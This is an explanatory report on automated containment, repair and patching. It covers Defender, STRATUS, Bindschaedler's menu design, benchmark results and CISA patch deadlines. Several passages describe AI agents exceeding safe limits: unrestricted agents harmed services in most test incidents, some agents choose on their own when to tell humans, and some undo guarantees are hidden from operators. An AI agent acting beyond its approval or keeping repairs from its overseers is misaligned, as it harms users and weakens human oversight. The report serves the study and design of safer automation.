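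An outside auditor would need a random sample of containment actions, the evidence behind each one, and reviewers to judge them without knowing what the software had concluded. Counting reversals wouldn't be enough, because analysts also release accounts after cleaning up a genuine attack. An absence of complaints wouldn't show much either, since a small firm may assume the software was right.

### What a wrong containment costs

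If the 99% figure held for every machine, it would justify acting first almost everywhere, because even the payment server in the earlier cost comparison had a threshold of about 91%.

But the cost of mistakes depends on which machines are isolated as well as how many. With the invented figures used earlier, wrongly isolating five laptops would cost $10,000. If one of the five were the payment server instead, the total would be $508,000. Elastic's *Isolate a host*, a competing product's manual, warns that automatic isolation can disrupt legitimate users or block critical business processes. A single action can also affect more machines than expected. When an analyst isolates a server running Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets one physical machine host many virtual ones, every virtual machine on it loses its network connection too.

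Microsoft avoids many of the most damaging mistakes by limiting automatic isolation to workstations. That limit may do more to make automatic isolation acceptable than raising precision from 98% to 99%. It doesn't protect the admissions desk, though, because the computer there is also a workstation.

### Files, keys, tokens and packages

Other services also act first against suspected attacks, but the ways to reverse their actions differ greatly. None of the four services in this table needs a language-model agent.

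| Service | Trigger | Action | Notice | Window | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, for files | The software judges a file malicious | Moves the file into quarantine | An entry in the Action center | 30 days for the restore command | Undo the action, or run the command on each computer |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), for access keys | AWS finds a customer's key in public, often in published code | Denies the key's user a list of risky operations | An email and a support case | No fixed end | Replace the key, then remove the restriction |
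| GitHub, for its own tokens | A working token appears in public code | Cancels the token | An email to the owner | None | Create a new token |
| PyPI, for software packages | An administrator finds a malware report credible | Stops people installing the package and its owners changing it | A banner on the package's page | No fixed end | An administrator clears the package or removes it |

Undoing a file quarantine comes closest to restoring the original state, but it carries some risks. Microsoft provides a command that restores every file that Defender quarantined on a computer under the customer's own rules in the past 30 days. An analyst who runs it to recover one harmless spreadsheet could also bring back real malware. The "Undo" button for a single action is safer, and it can also restore copies of the same file on other computers.

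The computer may be unable to restore a quarantined file that came from a shared folder if the temporary permission to reach that folder has expired. A restored file may also go straight back into quarantine unless somebody tells the software to allow it. Analysts who run commands on a suspect computer through Defender's Live Response feature can't undo the results through Defender.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, takes a smaller step when a customer's access key becomes public. The key lets a program use the customer's account, and thieves often use such keys to rent expensive servers. AWS blocks actions such as starting servers or creating users, but doesn't cancel the key. A shop's website that relies on the key to read product pictures will probably keep running. A mistaken restriction therefore does little harm, but a thief can still use the key's remaining permissions. Simply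 removing the restriction would be unsafe because the key remains public.

GitHub, where developers share code, goes further and cancels the exposed token. Even if GitHub could restore it, doing so would make no sense, because a token protects nothing once strangers have read it. The owner has to create a new token and enter it in every program that used the old one, which compensates for the cancellation rather than reversing it. A nightly backup that nobody remembers could fail until its token is replaced.

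Acting first without offering a reversal window is reasonable here. GitHub issued the token, so it can check that the token works, and it can see that the code is public. Unlike Defender with the laptop, it doesn't need to infer what an attacker intends.

On PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language, administrators decide both whether to quarantine a suspicious package and whether to release it. The owner is still notified only afterwards, and has to appeal because they can't reverse the quarantine themselves. Quarantine lets administrators block a package without immediately deleting it, which is harder to reverse. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, reported at the end of 2024 that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August and released only one. As with Microsoft's precision figure, the people who took the action also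 judged whether it was right. Quarantine also doesn't protect developers who have already installed a malicious package.

### Locking out the people who can undo it

In Microsoft's version of attack disruption for small businesses, only users with the Security Administrator role can release a contained device or re-enable a user. A firm with 40 employees may have two such people. If an attacker takes over one of their accounts and the software disables both accounts, nobody can release devices or re-enable users.

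The usual protection is an emergency account, sometimes called a break-glass account, which is an administrator account that nobody uses for daily work and whose credentials the company stores offline. It should exist only in the cloud service, so that it still works if the company's own directory servers fail. The company also has to put the account on the exclusion list, because attack disruption can disable cloud accounts too.

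Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* specifies that exclusions apply to attack disruption but not to responses triggered by custom detections, which are rules that customers write themselves. A rule that disables any account that signs in from an unknown device could therefore lock out the emergency account the first time somebody needs it, even if it is on the exclusion list.

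The analyst also needs a working computer. *Exclusions*, by Alert Logic, another security company, suggests listing as exclusions the computers that the customer's security team uses, the addresses of the customer's data centres, and the servers through which staff connect from home. An automatic rule that blocked those servers would cut off an on-call analyst working from home at the moment of the alert.

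Each exclusion gives attackers a place where the software won't respond, and emergency accounts are especially valuable to them because those accounts can do anything. A company should therefore exclude very few accounts, protect them with a physical security key and alert several people whenever anyone signs in to one. Excluding every administrator would prevent lockouts more reliably but remove the protection from the accounts attackers most want.

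### When an attacker wants the containment

An intruder may trigger containment on purpose to disrupt the victim. Enriquez found that an attacker could make Defender disable every account in a small test organisation, including the domain administrator's.

The finding comes from one student's laboratory, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often or whether a larger and better-configured company would be as vulnerable. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that companies must tune these features carefully, or attackers could disrupt administrators' accounts and slow the response.

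Even a system with 100% precision could do what an attacker wants, because an intruder who provokes containment really is attacking, so the alarm counts as correct. The weakness is how much the software may disable after a correct alarm, which Microsoft's figure doesn't measure.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker do serious damage. The spokesperson said companies that want more control can adjust the automation level for groups of devices and exclude particular users, devices or addresses.

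That advice is sound but incomplete. Switching the feature off would protect a company from provoked lockouts but slow its response to ransomware, which is probably the more common danger. A properly excluded emergency account would let staff begin to recover from what Enriquez describes. But exclusions protect only the accounts someone thought to list, so the software could still disable the accounts of several hundred other employees. To prevent that, a company needs a cap on open actions, which the spokesperson didn't mention.

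### Language-model agents in the security team

Attack disruption chooses from a fixed list of actions. A language-model agent could read the evidence, combine steps in new ways and write its own plan, which would make its mistakes harder to anticipate.

The Risk Reduction Agent, a planning agent that Microsoft announced for its Ignite conference in 2026, still needs staff approval before anything it proposes takes effect. According to Microsoft, it looks for computers with a known security hole that the customer can't yet patch. It can propose a "shield", a temporary restriction that closes the route an attacker would use. It first simulates the plan against 90 days of the customer's recorded activity, so that staff can see what the shield would have disrupted.

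The simulation should catch most everyday conflicts, but it could miss a connection that the accounts department uses only at the end of the financial year.

During an attack, Microsoft's attack disruption software picks the exposed computers and restricts their connections without approval, then notifies staff, who can roll back any restriction with one click. At other times, the same kind of restriction needs approval first. The capability is still in preview but is on by default. Microsoft calls it AI-based but doesn't specify whether a language model selects the restrictions during an attack.

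These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products. The announcement doesn't report how often a shield blocked legitimate work or how often staff rejected the agent's plans.

Most public benchmarks for security work do not measure containment decisions. CyberSOCEval, which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike released in 2025, tests language models with questions about malware and reports on attackers. ExCyTIn-Bench, from a team that included Microsoft researchers, has models search the logs of simulated attacks for answers. Both test whether a model can investigate, not whether it can correctly decide when to cut off an employee's access. Security vendors helped build both.

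A good test of automatic containment would mix real attacks with harmless lookalikes, such as a backup program that runs at 02:00, and give the agent the power to disable accounts. It would count both the intruders stopped and the employees wrongly locked out. It should also include attackers who want the agent to lock people out, and commands whose replies are lost.

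## Automatic repair of failed services

A wrong repair often does less damage than a wrong containment action, because repair starts with something that has already failed, while containment takes away something that works, such as an employee's laptop. For more than a decade, companies that run large online services have let software restart servers and move work between machines without approval. Most of that software follows fixed rules, sometimes alongside trained models. Language-model agents that choose their own repairs are newer, and most of the evidence about them comes from test systems.

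### Restoring service before finding the cause

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, runs several customers' virtual machines on each physical computer. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) gives a timeline for one computer that crashed at 01:09, taking 17 virtual machines offline. Azure's control software tried a restart at 02:07, detected no sign that it had worked, and recreated the virtual machines on another computer at 02:23. The diagnosis, which pointed to a faulty disk, finished at 06:13. Waiting for it would have extended the outage from 74 minutes to about five hours.

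Engineers call an action that reduces the effect of a fault a mitigation, whether or not it removes the cause. Jennifer Mace, a reliability engineer at Google, recommends in Mace (2020), *Generic mitigations*, that every service have one or two that work against many kinds of outage. Mace (2019) explains that staff can use them before they fully understand the cause. Four repairs of this type are common:

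| Repair | When it helps | What it costs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | A program has hung or run out of memory | Unsaved work, requests in progress and evidence held in memory | Nobody can; staff can only restart again |
| Move work to another machine | The machine is failing | A pause, or a full restart if the work can't move while running | Move it back, if the old machine is healthy |
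| Add capacity | Demand has surged | The rent | Remove the extra machines |
| Return to the last configuration | A recent change caused the fault | Whatever the change had improved | Apply the change again |

A restart can't be undone, but it is often worth doing before an engineer responds. Suppose a shop's checkout has stopped, which costs $1,000 a minute, and the engineer on call needs 25 minutes to answer. If a restart would fix it, restarting at once saves $25,000. If not, the restart itself loses no sales, but it may wipe evidence from memory and delay the real repair by two minutes, which would cost $2,000. By the earlier formula, the agent should restart the checkout if the chance of success is above about 7%.

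Now suppose the checkout is only slow and loses $50 a minute. An immediate restart saves $1,250 if it works. A failed restart takes the whole checkout offline for a minute and causes the same two-minute delay, which together cost about $1,050. The threshold rises to 46% because a failed restart also stops the sales that the slow checkout was still making.

A restart can also affect services that were working. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, examined records from Alibaba, where large applications consist of many small services that call one another. Restarting one service affected a median of eight services, and 177 in the worst case.

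Returning to the last configuration requires preparation. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends choosing a "big red button", a simple action that reverts a risky change, before making the change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer responsible for a risky change unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread.

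### Rules that repair whole fleets

Facebook, now Meta, introduced its repair software, FBAR, in 2011. In Facebook's example, a web server's hard drive fails and the monitoring system raises an alert. FBAR confirms the damage, takes the server out of service and requests a new drive. Once a technician has fitted the drive, FBAR checks the server and returns it to service. Two engineers maintained FBAR, which managed more than half of the company's infrastructure and, by the company's estimate, did the work of about 200 administrators. Facebook's account does not include the number of healthy servers that FBAR removed by mistake.

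FBAR later became the first stage of a longer process. If it can't repair a server, a second program can reinstall the server's software, and if that fails too, a technician gets a ticket. For faults the rules don't cover, Facebook (2020) used a model trained on past repairs. Each type of repair had its own confidence threshold, based on the consequences of right and wrong predictions. The company sometimes preferred to try a reboot first because it was quick and needed no technician.

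According to Meta (2021), FBAR checks before acting that nobody has blocked that type of event and that the repair would not exceed a limit on simultaneous repairs. This limit works like the cap on open actions and keeps a faulty test from taking every server out of service at once. For more invasive repairs, FBAR usually moves users' traffic elsewhere first.

These accounts describe no message to a human except the technician's ticket, so most of FBAR's work is closer to acting and keeping a log than to execute-then-notify. That is reasonable for one web server among thousands, since the others can take over its work.

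Microsoft also acted on predicted failures. Thirty-one hours before the crash in the timeline above, its software had given the computer a 70% chance of failing, but the warning triggered no action. Acting on a prediction is riskier than repairing a failure, because the machine still works and the prediction may be wrong. Microsoft's original plan was to stop placing new virtual machines on the suspect computer, move the existing ones it could, wait seven days, forcibly move the rest, and send the computer for repair. If the computer was still healthy after a week, the forced move disrupted customers unnecessarily.

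Narya, described by Levy and colleagues, replaced that plan with continuous experiments. Written rules and trained models predict failures, and Narya then picks an action at random according to set probabilities. It might do nothing in 10% of cases, stop assigning new work to the computer in 60% and move the virtual machines in 30%. It counts the interruptions that follow each action and can shift the probabilities towards the one that works best. In nine experiments on Azure's production machines, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed plan. Always choosing the best action would have reduced them by about 35%.

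This is better evidence than most operators publish, because it compares actions on real customers. But some customers get the worse action while Microsoft finds out which one that is.

Narya's successor has run since 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it further reduced reboots by more than 36%, but they don't describe the comparison behind that figure. The system stops assigning new work to a suspect computer and moves virtual machines off it where possible. If it can't move one, the customer gets a notice and up to seven days to move it themselves. The customer can choose when to move but can't reverse Microsoft's decision to repair the computer, so this isn't a reversal window.

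### How STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair

A language-model agent can attempt repairs that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also make the failure worse. The system in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) therefore undoes any attempt that leaves the service worse off than before.

STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent detects failures, the diagnosis agent looks for the cause, the mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and the undo agent reverses failed attempts. The first three use language models, while the undo agent mechanically follows a list. Fixed program logic determines which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can read the state of the system but not change it.

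The severity of a failure is

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to users about matters such as speed), and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* are positive and show how much each item matters. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

In each attempt, STRATUS first records a checkpoint of the current state and its severity. The mitigation agent then executes a plan of up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS commits the changes. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, STRATUS aborts the attempt and the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

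STRATUS records each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the change altered. Its undo agent reverses the latest change first. STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones.

In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15. The mitigation agent shuts down every copy of a service, switches it to a faulty image (the packaged software from which each copy starts), and starts three new copies. Severity rises to 24 during the attempt and reaches 30 at the end. Because severity is now higher than when the attempt began, STRATUS aborts, restores the old image and returns severity to 15.

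In the same set of examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 during a successful upgrade and then falls to 11. STRATUS would never complete that upgrade if it aborted as soon as severity rose, so it waits until the end of the plan to judge the result.

Between attempts, severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the failure, however many attempts the agent makes. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee "transactional no-regression". It holds because reading the system doesn't change severity, a commit can't raise it, and an abort restores the earlier value.

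### Where the guarantee stops

The proof covers only what the agents see between attempts, but people are still using the service during an attempt. While the mitigation agent has every copy of the service shut down, any request that needs it fails. Users therefore experience the rise to 30 that is hidden from the other agents.

The 20-command limit doesn't cap how long an attempt lasts, because one command can take a second or ten minutes. STRATUS can also retry up to nine times. If each of ten failed attempts took the service down for two minutes, customers would lose 20 minutes of service, even though severity returned to 15 after every attempt. An operator would also need to limit the duration of each attempt and the total disruption from all attempts.

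The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents, but its lock doesn't stop an engineer from running a command. If the engineer changes the same service during an attempt, restoring the checkpoint could erase that change, just as loading the old firewall rules erased the colleague's rule. A change in traffic can also distort the final comparison. STRATUS may abandon a good repair if an unrelated surge raises severity, or keep a bad one if a drop in demand lowers it.

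Another assumption is that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system. If the faulty image ran for two minutes and charged 40 customers twice, restoring the old image wouldn't refund them.

The severity score can also fall when service gets worse. Suppose alerts have a weight of 1, broken agreements 2 and unhealthy machines 3. Six alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 15. A repair that clears five alerts but breaks two more agreements lowers it to 14, so STRATUS keeps the repair even though users get worse service. STRATUS also keeps changes that leave severity unchanged, so useless changes can accumulate.

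Some harms raise no alert. In one test problem, every component of an application looked healthy, but 115 of 117 requests failed because one service was running the wrong program. STRATUS detected the failure because it sends test requests before it declares a repair finished. A service that responded promptly but with the wrong price would probably have passed this check.

STRATUS can notify a human when it finishes or needs help, but its undo stack is for reversing the agent's own failed attempts. Therefore, like Atomix and Cordon, it currently offers no reversal window.

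### Results on test problems

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into small cloud applications. With GPT-4o, it repaired nine of the 13 problems in AIOpsLab, compared with six for the best rival. In ITBench, it repaired nine of 18 (50%), while ITBench's own agent had a success rate of 9%.

They also removed parts of STRATUS to see which mattered:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
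|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69% | 50% |
| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 23% | 50% |
| Makes one attempt | 15% | 11% |

Undoing a failed attempt before retrying made a large difference in AIOpsLab, where retrying without undo solved only one more problem than not retrying. Undo made no difference in ITBench. Eight of the 18 ITBench problems disappeared when the agent restarted the affected parts, whereas a real misconfiguration would have remained. They disappeared because the program that injected the fault didn't recognise the new copies.

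The AIOpsLab result is also fragile. It comes from 13 problems, with the model's temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. At a temperature of 0.4, the success rate fell to 46%, the same as the best rival's. The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are old too, both dating from 2024.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and harder test from a team that includes several of the STRATUS researchers. It has 90 problems, including disk errors and failures with several causes, and a cleared alert doesn't count as proof of repair. The researchers ran STRATUS and two general programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, three times each per problem. They then repeated the tests with unrelated, temporary disturbances in the background, as in a real data centre.

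| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, with disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

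Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's 78.5% repair rate, the highest in the test, to undo and retry. But its lead over Claude Code with the same model is small enough to be due to chance, and with background disturbances STRATUS falls 15 points behind. The disturbances may interfere with the checks STRATUS uses to judge its own repairs, but the test doesn't establish the cause. Clark and colleagues didn't run STRATUS without undo, so their results don't show how much undo helps a stronger model.

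All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was only a background disturbance. When a disk was returning errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application and did not suggest checking the disk in any run. An agent that acts on such a diagnosis before notifying anyone may change a service that was working properly.

Between 22% and 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended with the service restored, depending on the agent and conditions. This supports restoring service before finding the cause, but an engineer shouldn't close the case just because the service is back. The benchmark doesn't measure how much additional disruption the agents caused, which an operator would need to know before letting an agent act first.

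### Limiting the agent to a menu of repairs

STRATUS lets a language model write commands, blocks the dangerous ones it recognises and undoes attempts that go wrong. Bindschaedler instead limits the model to seven actions: restarting a service, draining traffic away from it, restoring the traffic, cutting off an unstable dependency, limiting the rate of requests, changing the number of copies of the service, and returning to an earlier configuration.

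Each action has a type that specifies how to recover from it. Changing the number of copies is reversible, because the system can remove the copies it added. Draining traffic is compensatable, so it needs a matching step to restore the traffic. A restart is "restartable", which means only that the system can safely run it again. The system can't take irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately.

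A small trusted program, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, checks each plan before carrying it out. For example, it rejects a plan that touches unrelated services and gives the reason so that the agent can try again. The system works out which services are related by tracing recent requests from one service to the next. If it records only half of the requests, it finds 46% of the connections and may miss a service that a restart would disrupt.

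In live tests with GPT-4 on a small social-network application, an agent with unrestricted tools caused harm in 90% of 30 incidents. It caused no harm in 30 incidents with the menu, or in 50 incidents when another agent also reviewed its plans, though zero in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 7%. In a larger simulation, the rate fell from 77% with unrestricted tools to 24% with the menu, and to 4% with both the menu and the reviewer. The menu alone allowed substantial harm and the reviewer prevented most of it, at least under the simulation's cautious assumptions.

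Harm here means that errors or delays became more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds, not counting the first five seconds after the action, so a repair that took the whole service down for 20 seconds would count as harmless.

The agent's reasoning took about 13 seconds. Kubernetes, the widely used software that ran the application, restarts some services by itself in about ten seconds. With the agent, those services took 23 seconds to recover. It makes sense to try the automatic restart first and call the agent only if that fails.

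Bindschaedler didn't test the design against STRATUS. The menu prevents more mistakes, but it doesn't cover unusual repairs, such as correcting a wrong password in a database. The two approaches could work together, with undo for actions on the menu and prior approval for anything else.

### What an operations agent may do unasked

Companies now sell agents for this work, and Clark and colleagues list Azure SRE Agent, AWS DevOps Agent and Devin Oncall among them. Part of the demand comes from AI-written code. In the Google white paper *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that coding assistants increase the volume and complexity of software faster than the usual operational responses can handle.

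Before using such an agent, an operator needs to know which actions run without approval and who hears about them. The systems described above differ on both:

| System | Runs without approval | What it leaves to humans or blocks | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's repair software | Reboots, removal from service, reinstallation | Replacing parts | A technician, when a part needs replacing |
| Narya's successor | Closing a computer to new work, moving virtual machines | Moving those it can't move itself, replacing parts | The affected customer and the repair technicians |
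| STRATUS | Changes that it can undo | Blocks destructive commands | A human, when the agent finishes or needs help |
| Bindschaedler's design | The seven actions on the menu | Irreversible actions | The operator, if compensation fails |

According to its slogan, Devin Oncall answers pages first and escalates to a human "when needed". If the agent decides when that is, it operates at level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer informs the human only if it decides to. An agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed the checkout would then have no reason to alert anyone. The agent should therefore notify the engineer of every repair that changes the service, including those it considers successful.

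Operators have little evidence from production to help them choose. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, graded 1,003 studies of cloud and related systems by how researchers tested the systems, and found that 15.8% used production data or a working deployment. This figure is approximate because the grading relied on abstracts, which a language model helped to screen. The review lists dependable operation by agents as one of the main gaps.

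An operator can start by letting the agent propose repairs for real incidents without carrying them out, then allow one type of repair at a time, beginning with restarts of services that have completely stopped. The agent's cloud account should have only the permissions those repairs need. For example, if an online shop's agent can restart the checkout service but can't delete its database, a misunderstood approval setting won't let it delete the shop's orders.

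## Automatic patching and withdrawal of bad patches

Delaying a patch leaves a known vulnerability open, but a bad patch breaks the machine, and removing it reopens the vulnerability. Withdrawing a faulty patch is therefore riskier than undoing the response to a false alarm. If the 02:00 alert about the laptop was false, there was never an intruder, and the analyst can safely reconnect the laptop.

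An operator can also take the machine offline until a sound patch is ready. This prevents attacks on the flaw but stops the service. Most systems that install and withdraw patches follow fixed rules, but language models play a larger part in writing patches.

### From disclosure to attack

In October 2026, many organisations had to weigh these harms within a day. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known, had two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the patches came out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patches. In the 45 minutes after the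 announcement, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws. Within two hours it had seen hundreds of thousands.

Those counts probably overstate the immediate danger. Webglobe, a hosting company with 1,200 servers, also received thousands of suspicious requests, but its technical director says in *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a sponsored article on Lupa.cz, that most came from tools that check whether a server is vulnerable. PHP's security team found no working attack among the samples circulating straight after the announcement, and the first confirmed break-in, on a decoy server, came on 24 October. On that evidence, a company that took a day to install the patch would probably have escaped harm, but it couldn't have known that on 21 October. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to attack one of its decoys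 on 17 October, four days before a patch existed.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days in 2025, which means that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Faster patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists, though it can shorten them.

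The mean covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed. It also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days. Kutscher's measure has different start and end points, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

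An agent that installs every patch as fast as possible would therefore risk breaking machines to fix many vulnerabilities that nobody is about to exploit. It needs to identify the few patches that are urgent.

### Deadlines for US federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patching rules for US federal civilian agencies. In June 2026 it issued a directive that sorts flaws by four questions. CISA (2026) asks whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises the resulting deadlines:

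| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for a break-in | Known exploited flaws that give total control of the machine |
| Three days | Some others, such as an automatable attack that gives total control of an exposed machine |
| 14 days | Most other known exploited flaws, and several high-risk ones with no known exploitation |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable attack that gives partial control of an internal machine |
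| Next system upgrade | Flaws for which the answer to all four questions is favourable |

When CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, 1% of the flaws it counted fell into the three-day category and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Taking a machine off the public internet can lengthen the deadline for patching a flaw, and a report of exploitation can shorten it.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the full set of deadlines, but CISA has already imposed three-day limits for individual flaws. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA listed the PHP flaws on 26 October and required fixes by the 29th. For a flaw in Cisco Expressway, a gateway for company calls and meetings, the three days ran from Friday 20 November to Monday 23 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. An agency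 that relies on staff to start its patches would have needed someone working that weekend.

The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule everybody should follow, and notes that the directive doesn't address flaws that have no patch. Current practice falls far short of the deadlines. Tenable, which sells software for managing such flaws, cites a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, and that the median fix took 43 days.

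Checking for a break-in matters because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. If attackers are using the flaw, the agent should save the evidence in the machine's memory before a restart wipes it.

### A staged rollout, step by step

Suppose a company has 4,000 machines. At 08:00 the agent installs a patch on a first group of 20 and restarts them. It then runs health checks to see whether each machine has come back online, whether programs are crashing more than usual and whether a test purchase goes through. The agent has to count a machine that doesn't respond as failed, because a crashed machine can't report the crash.

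The agent waits four hours, since some faults take time to appear. If the checks still look good, it patches 200 more machines, then 1,000, then the remaining 2,780. It repeats the checks and the wait after each group. If too many machines fail, it halts the rollout, restores the earlier version on the machines it has patched and tells the engineer on duty.

The size of the groups and the length of the wait together limit the damage. The table shows how many machines would have a faulty patch by the time the fault appeared in the first group, assuming the checks caught it at once.

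| Time before the fault appears | Patched by then, with four-hour waits | Patched by then, with 24-hour waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 220 | 20 |
| 9 hours | 1,220 | 20 |
| 30 hours | 4,000 | 220 |

If the wait between groups is longer than the fault takes to appear, the patch harms at most the first group. But longer waits leave the other machines exposed for longer. The last group gets the patch after 12 hours in the faster rollout and after 72 hours in the slower one, which would take all of the three days a federal agency has.

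The waits don't have to be equal. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, wrote in 2020 that a typical release at the company waits at least an hour after the first small deployment, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. The longest wait comes early, when a fault has reached few customers.

A small first group limits harm but can miss a rare fault. If a patch crashes one machine in 100, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of including a machine that crashes. After the second group, the chance is 89%. The first group should include each important type of machine, because a test on twenty identical office laptops would not reveal a fault that affects only payment servers.

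Machines sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the patch, which complicates the checks. If 1% of healthy machines did so during any four-hour wait, an agent that halted at the first crash would stop 87% of good patches at the group of 200. The agent should instead compare the patched machines with similar unpatched ones over the same hours, and halt when the difference is too large to be due to chance.

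The agent should decide separately whether to halt a patch's rollout and whether to roll the patch back. Halting keeps a suspect patch off more machines, while rolling back reopens the security hole on machines that already have the patch. Removing a patch that crashes a server is probably worthwhile, but if the patch only stops the server from printing and attackers are already using the hole, leaving the patch in place may do less harm. An operator can set a separate threshold for rollback by comparing the harms of removing and keeping the patch, as for other actions.

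In many companies, measurements trigger the rollback and people learn of it afterwards. The rollback is itself an execute-then-notify action, so the engineer should be able to reverse it by reinstalling the patch. The notification should list the machines that are vulnerable again. The agent also has to mark the patch as withdrawn, or the nightly update job may reinstall it.

### Patching when there are only hours

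During the PHP emergency, few hosting companies could accept a 12-hour gap between patching their first and last servers. Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP across its servers in about three hours. The restarts made websites briefly unavailable. To avoid delaying the patch for one older version, the company temporarily left out a little-used extension, and this would have affected any site that relied on the extension.

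*php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026) describes another hosting company that patched its customers' servers without asking and posted a notice on its status page. A customer who never looked at that page might not have known about the change. The company reduced the risk by adding the security fix to the version of PHP each site already used. Rushing old sites onto a new version could have broken their themes and plugins.

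A company that can't patch at once can filter incoming requests in the meantime, which is also reversible. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports CISA's advice to take PHP systems offline until they can be patched, and notes that a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a site, may provide some protection. An agent could add the filter first, then roll out the patch more slowly. If the filter blocked legitimate customers, the agent could remove it without touching the patch.

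### Four ways to apply or withdraw an update

Microsoft, Apple and the WordPress project have each built automatic updates with some way to undo them. All four mechanisms in this table use fixed rules, and the descriptions follow their makers' documentation.

| Mechanism | What happens unasked | Who hears | How to remove it | What it can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Emergency Mitigation service | Blocks certain web requests or switches off a vulnerable component of a mail server | Administrators who read the server's event log | Block the measure by its identifier, then undo the change by hand | An installed security update |
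| Windows Known Issue Rollback | Switches off one faulty change from an earlier update | Readers of Microsoft's published list of known issues | Usually a later Windows update replaces it | Security fixes |
| Apple's Background Security Improvements | Installs small fixes to the Safari browser and system libraries, if automatic installation is on | Users who look in the settings | Remove it in the settings | A full system update |
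| WordPress plugin rollback | Restores the old plugin if an automatic update causes a fatal error | The site's administrator, by email | Happens automatically | Changes the new plugin made to the database |

Microsoft introduced the Exchange service in September 2021, after attackers had broken into many companies' mail servers that spring. The service checks for new instructions every hour. It closes a route that attackers are using, without patching the underlying flaw, until the administrator can install a proper update. In 2022 Microsoft distributed a blocking rule through the service and then had to revise it several times because researchers kept finding ways around it.

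Since the event log is the main notice, the service is closer to act-and-log than to execute-then-notify. An administrator could spend an hour troubleshooting a mail feature that the service had switched off. To reverse the change, the administrator has to delete the rule and also block it so that the service doesn't apply it again.

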